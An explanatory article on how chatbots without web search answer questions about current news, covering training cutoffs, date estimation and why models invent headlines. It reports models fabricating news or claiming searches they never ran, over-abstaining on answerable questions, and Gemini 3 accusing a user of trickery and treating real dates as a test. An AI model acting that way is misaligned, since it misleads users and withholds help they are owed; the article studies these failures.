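# How AI models without web search should answer questions about today's news

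## What happens when a model that cannot search is asked for today's news?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. The training text ends at some date, and a model on its own has no information about what happened afterwards. People still ask it what happened today, who holds an office now, or whether something they saw online is true. The large chatbot products can usually search the web before they answer, but many ways of using a model don't include search. The model then has to answer from what it learned in training.

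According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people now ask chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call chatbots their main source of news. These figures come from the institute's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Of those who use chatbots for news, 35% get the latest news that way, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in late August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Press Gazette, using the Reuters Institute's data, reported no rise in the US or the UK. Both may be right, because Pew asked later in the year and asked about use "at least sometimes" rather than weekly.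 Neither set of figures separates answers based on a web search from answers that were not.

### Frozen knowledge, and two ways to add to it

To build a model, developers gather text (web pages, books, computer code) up to some date. Training software feeds this text to the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment at each step. The software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the word or fragment that actually comes next slightly more probable. Through this process, facts that the text repeats often, such as the name of a long-serving head of government, become recoverable from the weights. A shorter round of training on sample conversations and graded answers turns the model into an assistant. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model.

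Nothing a user types changes those weights. If someone tells the model that the government has fallen, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but it will still name the old government when the next person asks.

A model's *stated cutoff* is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Measured knowledge can thin out before then, and the date after which it falls to about chance is the *effective cutoff*. Training data is already somewhat out of date when a model is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and Anthropic does not plan to retire that model before September 2027, when its training data will be fourteen months old. Anthropic also gives June 2026 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026. A single date can also overstate how recent a model's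 knowledge is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025.

Older models stay in use too. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google gives January 2025 for Gemma 4, a family of models that people can download and run on their own machines.

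| Model | Date given by | Stated cutoff | Gap to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 30 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | March 2026 (some domains January 2025) | 8 months (some domains 22) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | July 2025 | 16 months |
| Gemma 4 | Google | January 2025 | 22 months |

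*Retrieval* can supply information missing from a model's frozen weights by fetching outside text, usually through a web search, for the model to read before it answers. The model writes a search query in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model uses them to write its answer. The weights don't change, so if the search returns nothing useful, the model has no more useful information than it had before.

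The other route is the *system prompt*, text that the developer places before the conversation. A model has no clock and cannot inspect the software around it, so it depends on this text for today's date and often for its own training cutoff. It receives a list of the tools it may use, each with a short description, in much the same way. If the list contains no search tool, the model cannot search, but it can still write "I have just checked the news" without having done so.

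According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the Claude website and phone apps use a system prompt to give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send text to the model and receive replies. An API developer who wants the model to have the date has to supply it.

A developer can also put news in the system prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about Anthropic's suspension of access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The passage gives the dates and tells Claude that it knows of these events "only from this notice". It instructs Claude to confirm the events rather than deny them, and to look for newer information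 if it can search or point the user to Anthropic's site if it cannot. Anthropic evidently expected that a model with no record of the suspension might deny it. A developer can write such a notice for an event it expects questions about, but nobody can write one for all the world's news.

### When a model answers without retrieval

The simplest case is an application built on an API without a search tool. OpenAI's documentation lists web search as one of ten tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, and the developer of a tutoring app or a customer-service bot may see no reason to include it. The organisation paying for API access can also disable search for everyone. Anthropic's *Models overview* warns developers that a request using web search can fail, even on a model that supports it, if an administrator has disabled the tool.

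Some products let users switch search off for privacy or speed, and a user may forget having done so. A model on a phone or an offline computer has no connection to search with. These models also tend to have the oldest knowledge, because people keep using a downloaded model until they replace it. For example, somebody who runs Gemma 4 on a laptop in December 2026 is using a model whose training data ends 22 months earlier.

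A search can also run and fail. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six commercial chatbots with search on 2,100 questions about same-day news. The chatbots got 1,497 of their 12,600 answers wrong. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, or about one in 22 of all answers, the chatbot had failed to find sufficiently relevant material. The true rate of failed searches was probably higher, because the questions were multiple-choice and a chatbot that found nothing could still pick the right option.

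Finally, a product that can search may not do so. Searching takes time and money, so many products let the model, or a smaller program in front of it, decide whether each question needs a search. "Who is prime minister?" may never trigger one because it looks easy to answer from the model's weights. Users may find this hard to notice, because the sign is usually an answer without links, and many people pay little attention to links. Across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute survey, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source.

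### Four kinds of request

How much a model can get right without search depends on what the user asks. In an imaginary country, Prime Minister Anna Berg won an election in 2023 and resigned in October 2026, when Jonas Lind took over. The model's training text ends in April 2026, and it is now December 2026.

**A request for today's headlines**, such as "What are the top stories this morning?", covers only events after the model's training cutoff, so any specific headline the model produces can be right only by luck. Google is cautious with such requests even though it has a search engine to draw on. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, for certain news queries, especially breaking news, and shows original reporting instead.

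A model asked for a current fact, such as who is prime minister, can answer from its weights, and the answer is often still right. How often depends on the fact and on the age of the model. Suppose every office in a list changes hands exactly once in four years, on dates spread evenly over that period. After 7 months (GPT-6 Astra's gap), about 15% of the holders will have changed, since 7 is about 15% of 48. After 22 months (Gemma 4's gap), about 46% will have changed. The same model can be nearly always right about capital cities, which hardly ever change, and nearly always wrong about share prices, which change by the minute.

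Someone who asks "Did Anna Berg resign?" has probably seen a report that she did and wants to check whether it's true. The model has no record of a resignation. That lack of a record would be good evidence against a resignation in 2019, because a lot is written when a prime minister resigns, but it is no evidence against one in October 2026. To treat the two cases differently, the model needs some idea of when its knowledge ends and what today's date is.

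**A question that assumes an event.** "Why did she resign?" assumes that she resigned. The user may be right about an event missing from the model's training data, or the question may contain a *false premise*, an untrue claim built into it. The model cannot tell these cases apart from its weights alone. Search does not reliably solve this problem. When the Stanford HAI researchers added a small false detail to questions about US and Canadian news, GPT-5's accuracy with search dropped to 19%.

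### Four ways to get it wrong

Asked for the morning's top stories, the model might reply, "Parliament passed the housing bill last night by 12 votes, and the central bank cut its rate to 3.25%." It has no text from that day, so it has invented plausible news. This is *fabrication*, presenting invented events, headlines, quotations or searches as real. The exact figures add to the harm because readers take them as a sign that somebody looked them up. Questions that assume an event can lead to smaller fabrications. Asked why an official resigned, the model might invent a reason, such as "She resigned because of ill health," which readers are more likely to believe because the resignation did happen.

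If a user asks whether Berg resigned, the model might reply, "No. Anna Berg has not resigned, and reports that she has are false." The model has treated the absence of a record as proof that she did not resign. This kind of *false denial* is especially harmful because a user who came to check a true report leaves believing it was a hoax. Some chatbots answered this way in January 2026 when people asked about the United States' capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

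"The prime minister is Anna Berg" is a *stale answer*, a statement that was true at the cutoff and no longer is, but is presented as current. It is perhaps the easiest of the four faults to miss, because the name is real, the sentence was correct for three years, and a user who has not followed the country's politics has no reason to doubt it. The model could have avoided the fault by including a date, since "Anna Berg was prime minister as of April 2026" is true in December and will stay true.

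The last fault is the opposite mistake, *over-abstention*, in which the model declines a question it could have answered correctly. Suppose someone asks who won the 2023 election, and the model replies, "I'm sorry, I don't have access to real-time information and can't answer questions about current politics." *Abstention*, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge, would have been reasonable for this morning's headlines, but the 2023 result dates from years before the training data ends. Over-abstention doesn't misinform users, but it leaves them without an answer, and those who encounter it repeatedly often learn to skip the model's warnings, including the ones that matter.

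Users have trouble catching these faults. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, just 24% of those who got news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true, and about half said they at least sometimes saw chatbot news they thought was inaccurate. Those answers cover chatbots with and without search, and they include only errors that people suspected, which would seldom include a well-written but outdated answer.

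A developer cannot simply fix these faults one at a time, either, because fixing one can worsen another. If the system prompt told the model to believe users about anything that happened after its cutoff, the model would no longer falsely deny Berg's resignation. But it would also stop resisting a user who, relying on a forged screenshot, asks why Jonas Lind was arrested last night.

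## Does a model know when its knowledge ends and what today's date is?

To answer the question about Anna Berg's resignation sensibly, a model needs *temporal self-knowledge*, the ability to tell where its knowledge ends, roughly what today's date is, and which facts may have changed in between. Current models have this ability only in part. One problem is that what a model can recall often ends months before its stated cutoff.

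### Why knowledge fades before the stated cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years after the first reports, in analyses, coverage of court cases, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions in other articles. A developer that stops collecting text in January 2026 has five years of writing about January 2021 and at most a few weeks of writing about January 2026. Since a model learns facts largely through repetition, it learns events from the last months before the cutoff less well.

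Anthropic publishes two dates for each model for this reason. The training data cutoff is when the training data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The two dates are five months apart for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and both are January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's help page for the general public gives only one date per model, and it isn't always the same kind of date. The page gives the training data cutoff for Haiku 4.5 (July 2025) but the reliable knowledge cutoff for Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025).

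Old copies of web pages in the training data also make a model's knowledge less current. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched several open training sets for versions of Wikipedia articles. One set, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. At that ratio, an article that changed at the start of 2023 would appear at least four times as often in its old form as in its new one. Most of the older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because other sites republish Wikipedia articles and a crawl made in 2023 still picks up versions from as early as 2016. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ by a few words and sometimes those that differ only in spacing. The model trained on RedPajama matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019.

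Repetition can also help developers. The Pile, another training set, includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 by design, and models trained on it matched March 2020 exactly. Without the extra copies, the match was less precise and shifted to an earlier date.

### Measuring the effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues located these dates with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* word fragments, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and text that it has learned well scores lower. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff. The method requires no search, but it works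 only on models that expose their probabilities. It identifies the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best and does not test whether the model can answer questions about dated facts.

A newer method uses verb tense to estimate which year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening "In 1960 there", compared the probability of "was" with that of "is" or "will", and repeated this for other years. The model's implied current year is the first in which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms. Across 13 models without assistant training, this estimate differed from the developers' data cutoff by 0.85 years on average, against 2.71 years for perplexity. The comparison is a little unfair to perplexity because it counts as an error the gap that Cheng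 and colleagues reported as their finding. For RedPajama, for example, perplexity gives 2019, while the data ends in 2023. Verb tense seems to be the better guide to when the training text ends, but it reveals little about how much the model retained from the final months.

For news, dated questions are a more direct test. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked each model 1,713 questions, about seven for every week since the start of 2021. One question was who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers drew the questions from news reports and discarded any that a well-informed person could have answered before the event. Models could reply "I don't know", and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which the average score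 dropped. Scores close to zero after the last drop indicate that the models were answering without search.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
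| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

*Results from Pęzik and colleagues.*

Asking a model for its cutoff is evidently a poor way to find it. The answers are mostly too early, and gpt-oss-120b's is two years earlier than even its measured cutoff. Its answer, September 2021, was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, which people discussed at length online, so it may be repeating training text about the older model.

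Claude Sonnet 4's average score drops in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may reflect separate phases of training. That is doubtful for the first step, because at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop at 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same fortnight. A change in the questions, or in the web text that all the developers use, seems more likely.

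Models differ widely in how often they abstain after the last drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 99% of the later questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 95%, but gpt-oss-120b abstained on only 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B on 13%. Some of the models most likely to answer anyway are ones that people can run on their own machines, where search is often missing.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured more recent models with retrieval switched off. Jia gave each model only a month, asked which way the market had gone, and repeated the question up to 20 times. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model offered a remembered answer more than a tenth of the time. Three small models never stopped offering answers, but they were right no more often than chance, so Jia assigned them no cutoff. The other twelve had measured cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Of the seven with a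 stated cutoff, five had an earlier measured cutoff, one had the same cutoff, and one had a cutoff a month later. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before its stated one, and Claude Sonnet 5's was three months before even its "reliable" date.

The two Gemini 2.5 models Jia tested fell seven to eight months short, with cutoffs in May or June 2024. This agrees well with the June 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash using entirely different questions. The exact month is less reliable, because changing the one-tenth threshold moved one of Jia's cutoffs by nine months, though it moved most by a month or less.

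### What models know and what they claim to know

These tests locate the end of a model's knowledge from outside. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest test of whether the model itself can locate it. The test, FinDendro, is a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from January 1999 to September 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 interest-rate outcomes at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The researchers wanted to know whether a model asked to "predict" past markets is really remembering them, but their method also suits questions about news. The prompts told the models to answer from their own knowledge, without browsing or tools.

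Each fact has four multiple-choice prompts. The value question is, for example, what US inflation was in June 2023, with the options 3.0% (correct), 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The recall prompt lists each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that does not know it. The prediction prompt is a request to predict the figure, again with a choice between already knowing the outcome and not knowing it. The dated prediction adds an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer as one would on that date.

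A model can get many such questions right without remembering anything. Inflation changes slowly, so the option closest to last month's figure is often correct. Qian and colleagues therefore scored accuracy without the 47% of numerical facts that can be answered this way. Interest rates stayed unchanged in 78% of cases, so the score gives equal weight to rises, cuts and unchanged months. It covers 1,007 numerical facts with four options each and 333 rate outcomes with three, so random guessing would score (1,007 × ¼ + 333 × ⅓) ÷ 1,340, or about 0.27.

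| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when claiming to know | Right when denying it | Denials after knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | not reported |

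*Results from Qian and colleagues. Claims to know cover all 2,226 facts; the other columns cover the 1,340 controlled ones.*

GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly and claimed to know 38%, but the 38% includes easy facts that the 76% leaves out. A calculation from the other published figures shows that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 facts that count towards its accuracy, which is still far below 76%. Within the period that GPT-5 knows about, it denied knowing 46% of the facts but picked the right value for three quarters of those.

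Some of these denials may be reasonable. GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the correct $55.51 from four options. Recognising a price in a short list is easier than producing it, and a careful person might also call that choice a guess. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%, whereas all four large models claimed to know about as many interest-rate decisions as they got right. A resignation or an election result is more like a rate decision than a share price, so the overall figures probably exaggerate how often GPT-5 would wrongly deny knowing a piece of news.

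Qian and colleagues place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. It disclaimed knowledge of all 231 controlled facts from later dates, as a user without search would want. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters too long, and it still claimed to know 22% of the facts from after its knowledge ended. With a lower accuracy threshold, the gap between the end of Llama's knowledge and the end of its claims stays at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's gap grows from one quarter to six.

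Llama-3.3-70B also shows how much a measured cutoff depends on the questions. Its stated cutoff is December 2023, but its knowledge ends in September 2023 when measured with news questions and in mid-2021 when measured with FinDendro. Newspapers and websites repeat a murdered executive's name thousands of times but rarely repeat a given month's average yen exchange rate. A model without search may therefore recall a major event from just before its cutoff but lack reliable information about minor ones from a year or two earlier.

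The dated prediction tests whether a date in the prompt changes any of this. The date changed how the models described their answers but not which answers they could give. When told to answer as of a past date, GPT-5 claimed prior knowledge of 1% of the facts, down from 39%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o's claims fell from 33% to 4% and Llama's from 63% to zero, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%.

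Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, using prompts alone and no search. They told Llama-3.3-70B to act as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of a historical event, then asked whether that event had ever occurred. The model gave the required "no" between 67% and 75% of the time. This rose to about 90% when it first had to restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years. A developer can't make a model forget with an instruction, and putting a later date in the system prompt can't give it knowledge of the months after its training data ends.

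FinDendro covers only financial facts about one country, and its models choose from preset options instead of answering freely. Qian and colleagues sent each prompt only once, and the models they tested are older than today's. GPT-5's result suggests that a model can learn to stop claiming knowledge where its knowledge ends, but not that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 does so.

### Why a model without a date assumes that no time has passed

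All of a model's training text was written before the cutoff, so phrases in it like "this year" and "the new government" refer to a time before people began using the model. When nothing in the conversation gives the date, the natural guess is that the present is the most recent period in the training text.

Van Adrichem and colleagues studied how OLMo 2, a pair of open models they ran without search, comes to state a particular year. Before assistant training, the models had no consistent answer. Their replies averaged between 2011 and 2016 depending on the model and stage, and they gave their chosen year a probability of only about 5%. After training on sample conversations, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of 52% to 60%. Their training data ended in December 2023. To check where the answer came from, the researchers added 200 to every year in the sample conversations,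 and a model trained on the altered set answered 2223. A model trained on the conversations with the years removed answered 2021. So the year a model states comes largely from the dates in its sample conversations, which developers assemble before release.

A system prompt can correct the year a model gives, but this works better in some models than in others. One test gave an OLMo 2 model system prompts stating the current year, covering all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After training with such prompts, the model gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% without that training. Three of five Qwen3.5 models followed the prompt every time, but Gemma 3 27B did so in only 30% of cases. Most of these years are implausible, so the test is harder than telling a 2025 model that it is 2026.

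The verb tenses hardly changed. The model that repeated the year correctly 94.6% of the time used a tense that matched it in only 1.7% of cases. Such a model could give today's date when asked and then describe a summit held last spring as still to come.

### How a model could estimate the date

A model without a date can do better by reasoning about when people use models. Claude Opus 4.7 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, dates its release to 16 April. Counting from the end of January, the model was already two and a half months out of date on its first day. If people use it evenly for a year, the average conversation falls half a year after the release:

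average gap = 2.5 months + (12 months ÷ 2) = 8.5 months

Without other clues, the model's best estimate of the date would be mid-October 2026. About 71% of its conversations would fall in 2026 and the rest in 2027, so "probably 2026" would be a fair answer to a question about the year. The same calculation can also give a later year than the cutoff year. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September, so if its use were even, two thirds of its first year's conversations would take place in 2027, and it would usually be wrong to assume that the year was still 2026.

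Assuming that a model is used evenly over time is a simplification. A new model probably attracts most of its users in the first months and loses many to its successor, which makes the average date of use earlier. Companies that build software on a fixed version make it later.

A model's training text also can't include its own release date, because the release comes later. The model has to estimate the gap between its cutoff and its release from earlier models, and that gap varies. According to the dates that Pęzik and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 4 appeared about four months after its stated cutoff, that version of GPT-4o after ten months and Llama-3.3-70B after about a year. A developer can't set one figure for a whole model family either. Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 and the later Opus 4.8 the same January 2026 cutoff, so Opus 4.8 was released longer after its cutoff.

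A model that has no stated cutoff and judges from its own memory needs a second correction in the same direction. Its training data covers the last months thinly, so its knowledge will seem to end earlier than it does. GPT-5.5's measured knowledge stopped in June 2025, half a year before its stated cutoff. A model in that position should add about six months to reach the real end of its data, then perhaps eight more for the gap between cutoff and use. That puts today's date at August 2026, more than a year after its knowledge seems to stop.

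Any evidence of the date in the conversation, such as a timestamp in a file or a user's mention of an unfamiliar software version, should count for more than this estimate. The model should normally accept a date given in the system prompt, since the developer's software can get it from the system clock.

### When a model disputes the date

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 before Google released it on 18 November 2025, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. According to Karpathy's account, quoted at length in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Karpathy showed it news articles, Wikipedia entries and image search results. The model called them all fakes and pointed to details in the pictures as proof that an AI had generated them. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool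 was off. Once the tool was on, the model searched and accepted the date.

According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024. Karpathy also suspected that this early version had an outdated system prompt. If so, the developer's instruction conflicted with pictures from the user that the model couldn't verify, so some resistance was defensible.

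In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported asking the released model to edit a factual article, a task that needs no search. In its written reasoning, the model treated the date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, as a fiction set in the future, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as an invention. The date was correct, so an outdated prompt can't explain the error. The reply contained only the suggested edits and showed none of this reasoning.

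Search did not fully solve the problem either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes tests from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro answered ordinary questions with search in use and the correct date in the prompt. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results behind that answer as signs of "alternate reality or satire". The paper reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, after spending a good deal of effort keeping track of a supposed hypothetical.

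These reports come from people who noticed something odd, so they can't show how often it happens. They also concern a single model, which Google has since followed with newer ones. Blair thinks Google trained the model too heavily on tests, so it came to treat everything as a test. There may be a simpler cause that applies to any model. Training text contains no factual reports of events after the cutoff, so a model that reads "18 November 2025" in its prompt has seen such late dates almost only in forecasts, plans and fiction.

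Jia's experiments fit this explanation, because the models readily accepted false dates from the past. With retrieval off, Jia gave them real economic data under a date five and a half years away from the true one. When the false date fell in a financial crisis, the forecasts became gloomier, although the figures came from another time. All six of the 2026 models that Jia tested did this. The training text contains plenty of real reporting from past dates like these, but none from after the cutoff. A model that treats the true date as fiction is also likely to treat true reports from that date as fiction and deny the events they describe.

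## Why would a model invent news?

A model that cannot tell true reports from false ones about events after its cutoff also cannot check its own sentences about those events. Fabrication comes from the way a model writes and does not require any intention to mislead. Assistant training has so far reduced it but not eliminated it.

### How a model fills in the form

Suppose someone asks a model without search for this morning's five top headlines. The software running the model picks the first word of the reply, usually from among the most probable. The reply is likely to open with either "I can't", which is common in sample conversations about live information, or "Here are", which begins most helpful replies to a request for a list. The opening affects the rest of the reply because the model treats its own words as part of the text it is continuing. After "Here are this morning's top stories:",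 a numbered list is far more probable than an admission of ignorance.

The training text contains a vast number of headlines, and most name a person or an institution, followed by a present-tense verb and an outcome. Words like "cuts" and "holds" are likely to follow "Central bank". A figure is almost certain to follow "cuts rate to", because such headlines nearly always contain one. Berg was prime minister for the last three years of the training text, so her name will probably turn up in the list, although she resigned in October.

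A language model gives each possible next word a probability based on how well it fits the text so far, given what the model learned in training. No step compares the resulting sentence with actual events. For a famous past event, the most probable continuation is usually true. The model's training included nothing about this morning's news, but it can produce a sentence about it just as easily.

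The details that make an invented headline convincing also make it almost certain to be false. Say the model has a one in five chance of picking a topic that is in the news, a one in three chance of getting the outcome right, and a one in ten chance of getting the figure right:

1/5 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/150

Each choice was reasonable, yet the headline will be wrong 149 times out of 150.

Even small models can write news headlines without search. *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 14 small models, running on one desktop computer, wrote 28,000 fake headlines. The headlines averaged 12.8 words, and most of the models refused fewer than one request in a thousand. The researchers had asked for fakes, so the result doesn't show how often such models would present invented headlines as real.

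Names seem harder for a model to supply than topics. In *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025), machine-written headlines could pass as real on most measures but rarely contained proper nouns. They also had lower perplexity than journalists' headlines, meaning they were more predictable. A model with little information may well produce something generic, such as a bank cutting its rate. A question about a particular country or newspaper can prompt the model to add names.

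Asking the model to reread its list would probably not help. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on news passages they had already retrieved. They showed each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models could not tell fabricated articles from genuine news.

### Why the first round of training produces errors

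The best-known general explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a plausible falsehood, so it covers more than fabrication. The researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

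Their explanation begins with the first round of training, in which a model learns to continue text. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

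error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, which is normally tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives the accepted statements and the share of the training text they make up. It should be close to zero after the first round of training, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

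The formula holds because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to errors in writing. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If it wrongly rejects a true statement, it gives that statement too little probability, and nearly all of the missing probability goes to false statements because they far outnumber true ones.

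Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, so if the date is missing from its training text, it sorts right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its sorting error is about ½, and the formula gives an error rate in writing of nearly 1. The theorem assumes that users ask about the same range of things as the training text covers, which isn't true when they ask about this morning's news. But the conclusion should still hold, because the model has even less to go on.

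The theory also predicts errors about events from before the cutoff. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training. This estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Much local news appears in only one article, so a model could easily invent details of a council vote from two years before its cutoff.

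"I don't know" counts as a valid statement in this theory, so a model could avoid these errors by saying it often enough. But a newly trained model says it only about as often as it appears in the training text, and journalists never write on a newspaper's front page that they don't know the news.

*Innovation* (2026) points to a weakness in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier version of the theory. In that version, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from, so a true report of an event after the cutoff could count as a hallucination. In the 2025 version, the researcher defines which statements are errors and can base that on whether they are true. The difference matters little for invented headlines, which are true only by luck under either definition.

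### How grading rewards guessing

Assistant training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests works against this. A right answer typically scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, then

average score for guessing = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

average score for "I don't know" = 0

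If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that included something made up. Developers compete on such tests, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

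OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, compares several models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, leaving about 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, leaving about 52% unanswered. Someone who looks only at right answers would choose o4-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

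The argument fits some questions about news better than others. If someone asks a model who is prime minister seven months after its cutoff, a guess may well have an 85% chance of being right, so guessing earns 0.85 of a mark on average. The invented headline above has a one in 150 chance of being right, so guessing earns less than 0.01. Grading therefore creates hardly any direct incentive to make up this morning's news. More probably, a model learns to answer everything from the many questions where guessing raises its score, and then does the same when someone asks for headlines.

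Kalai and colleagues dispute other writers' claim that hallucination is inevitable however models are graded. They argue that it is inevitable only for models that have had just the first round of training. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to all others. It would never hallucinate, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot. The paper does not include an experiment comparing otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from grading.

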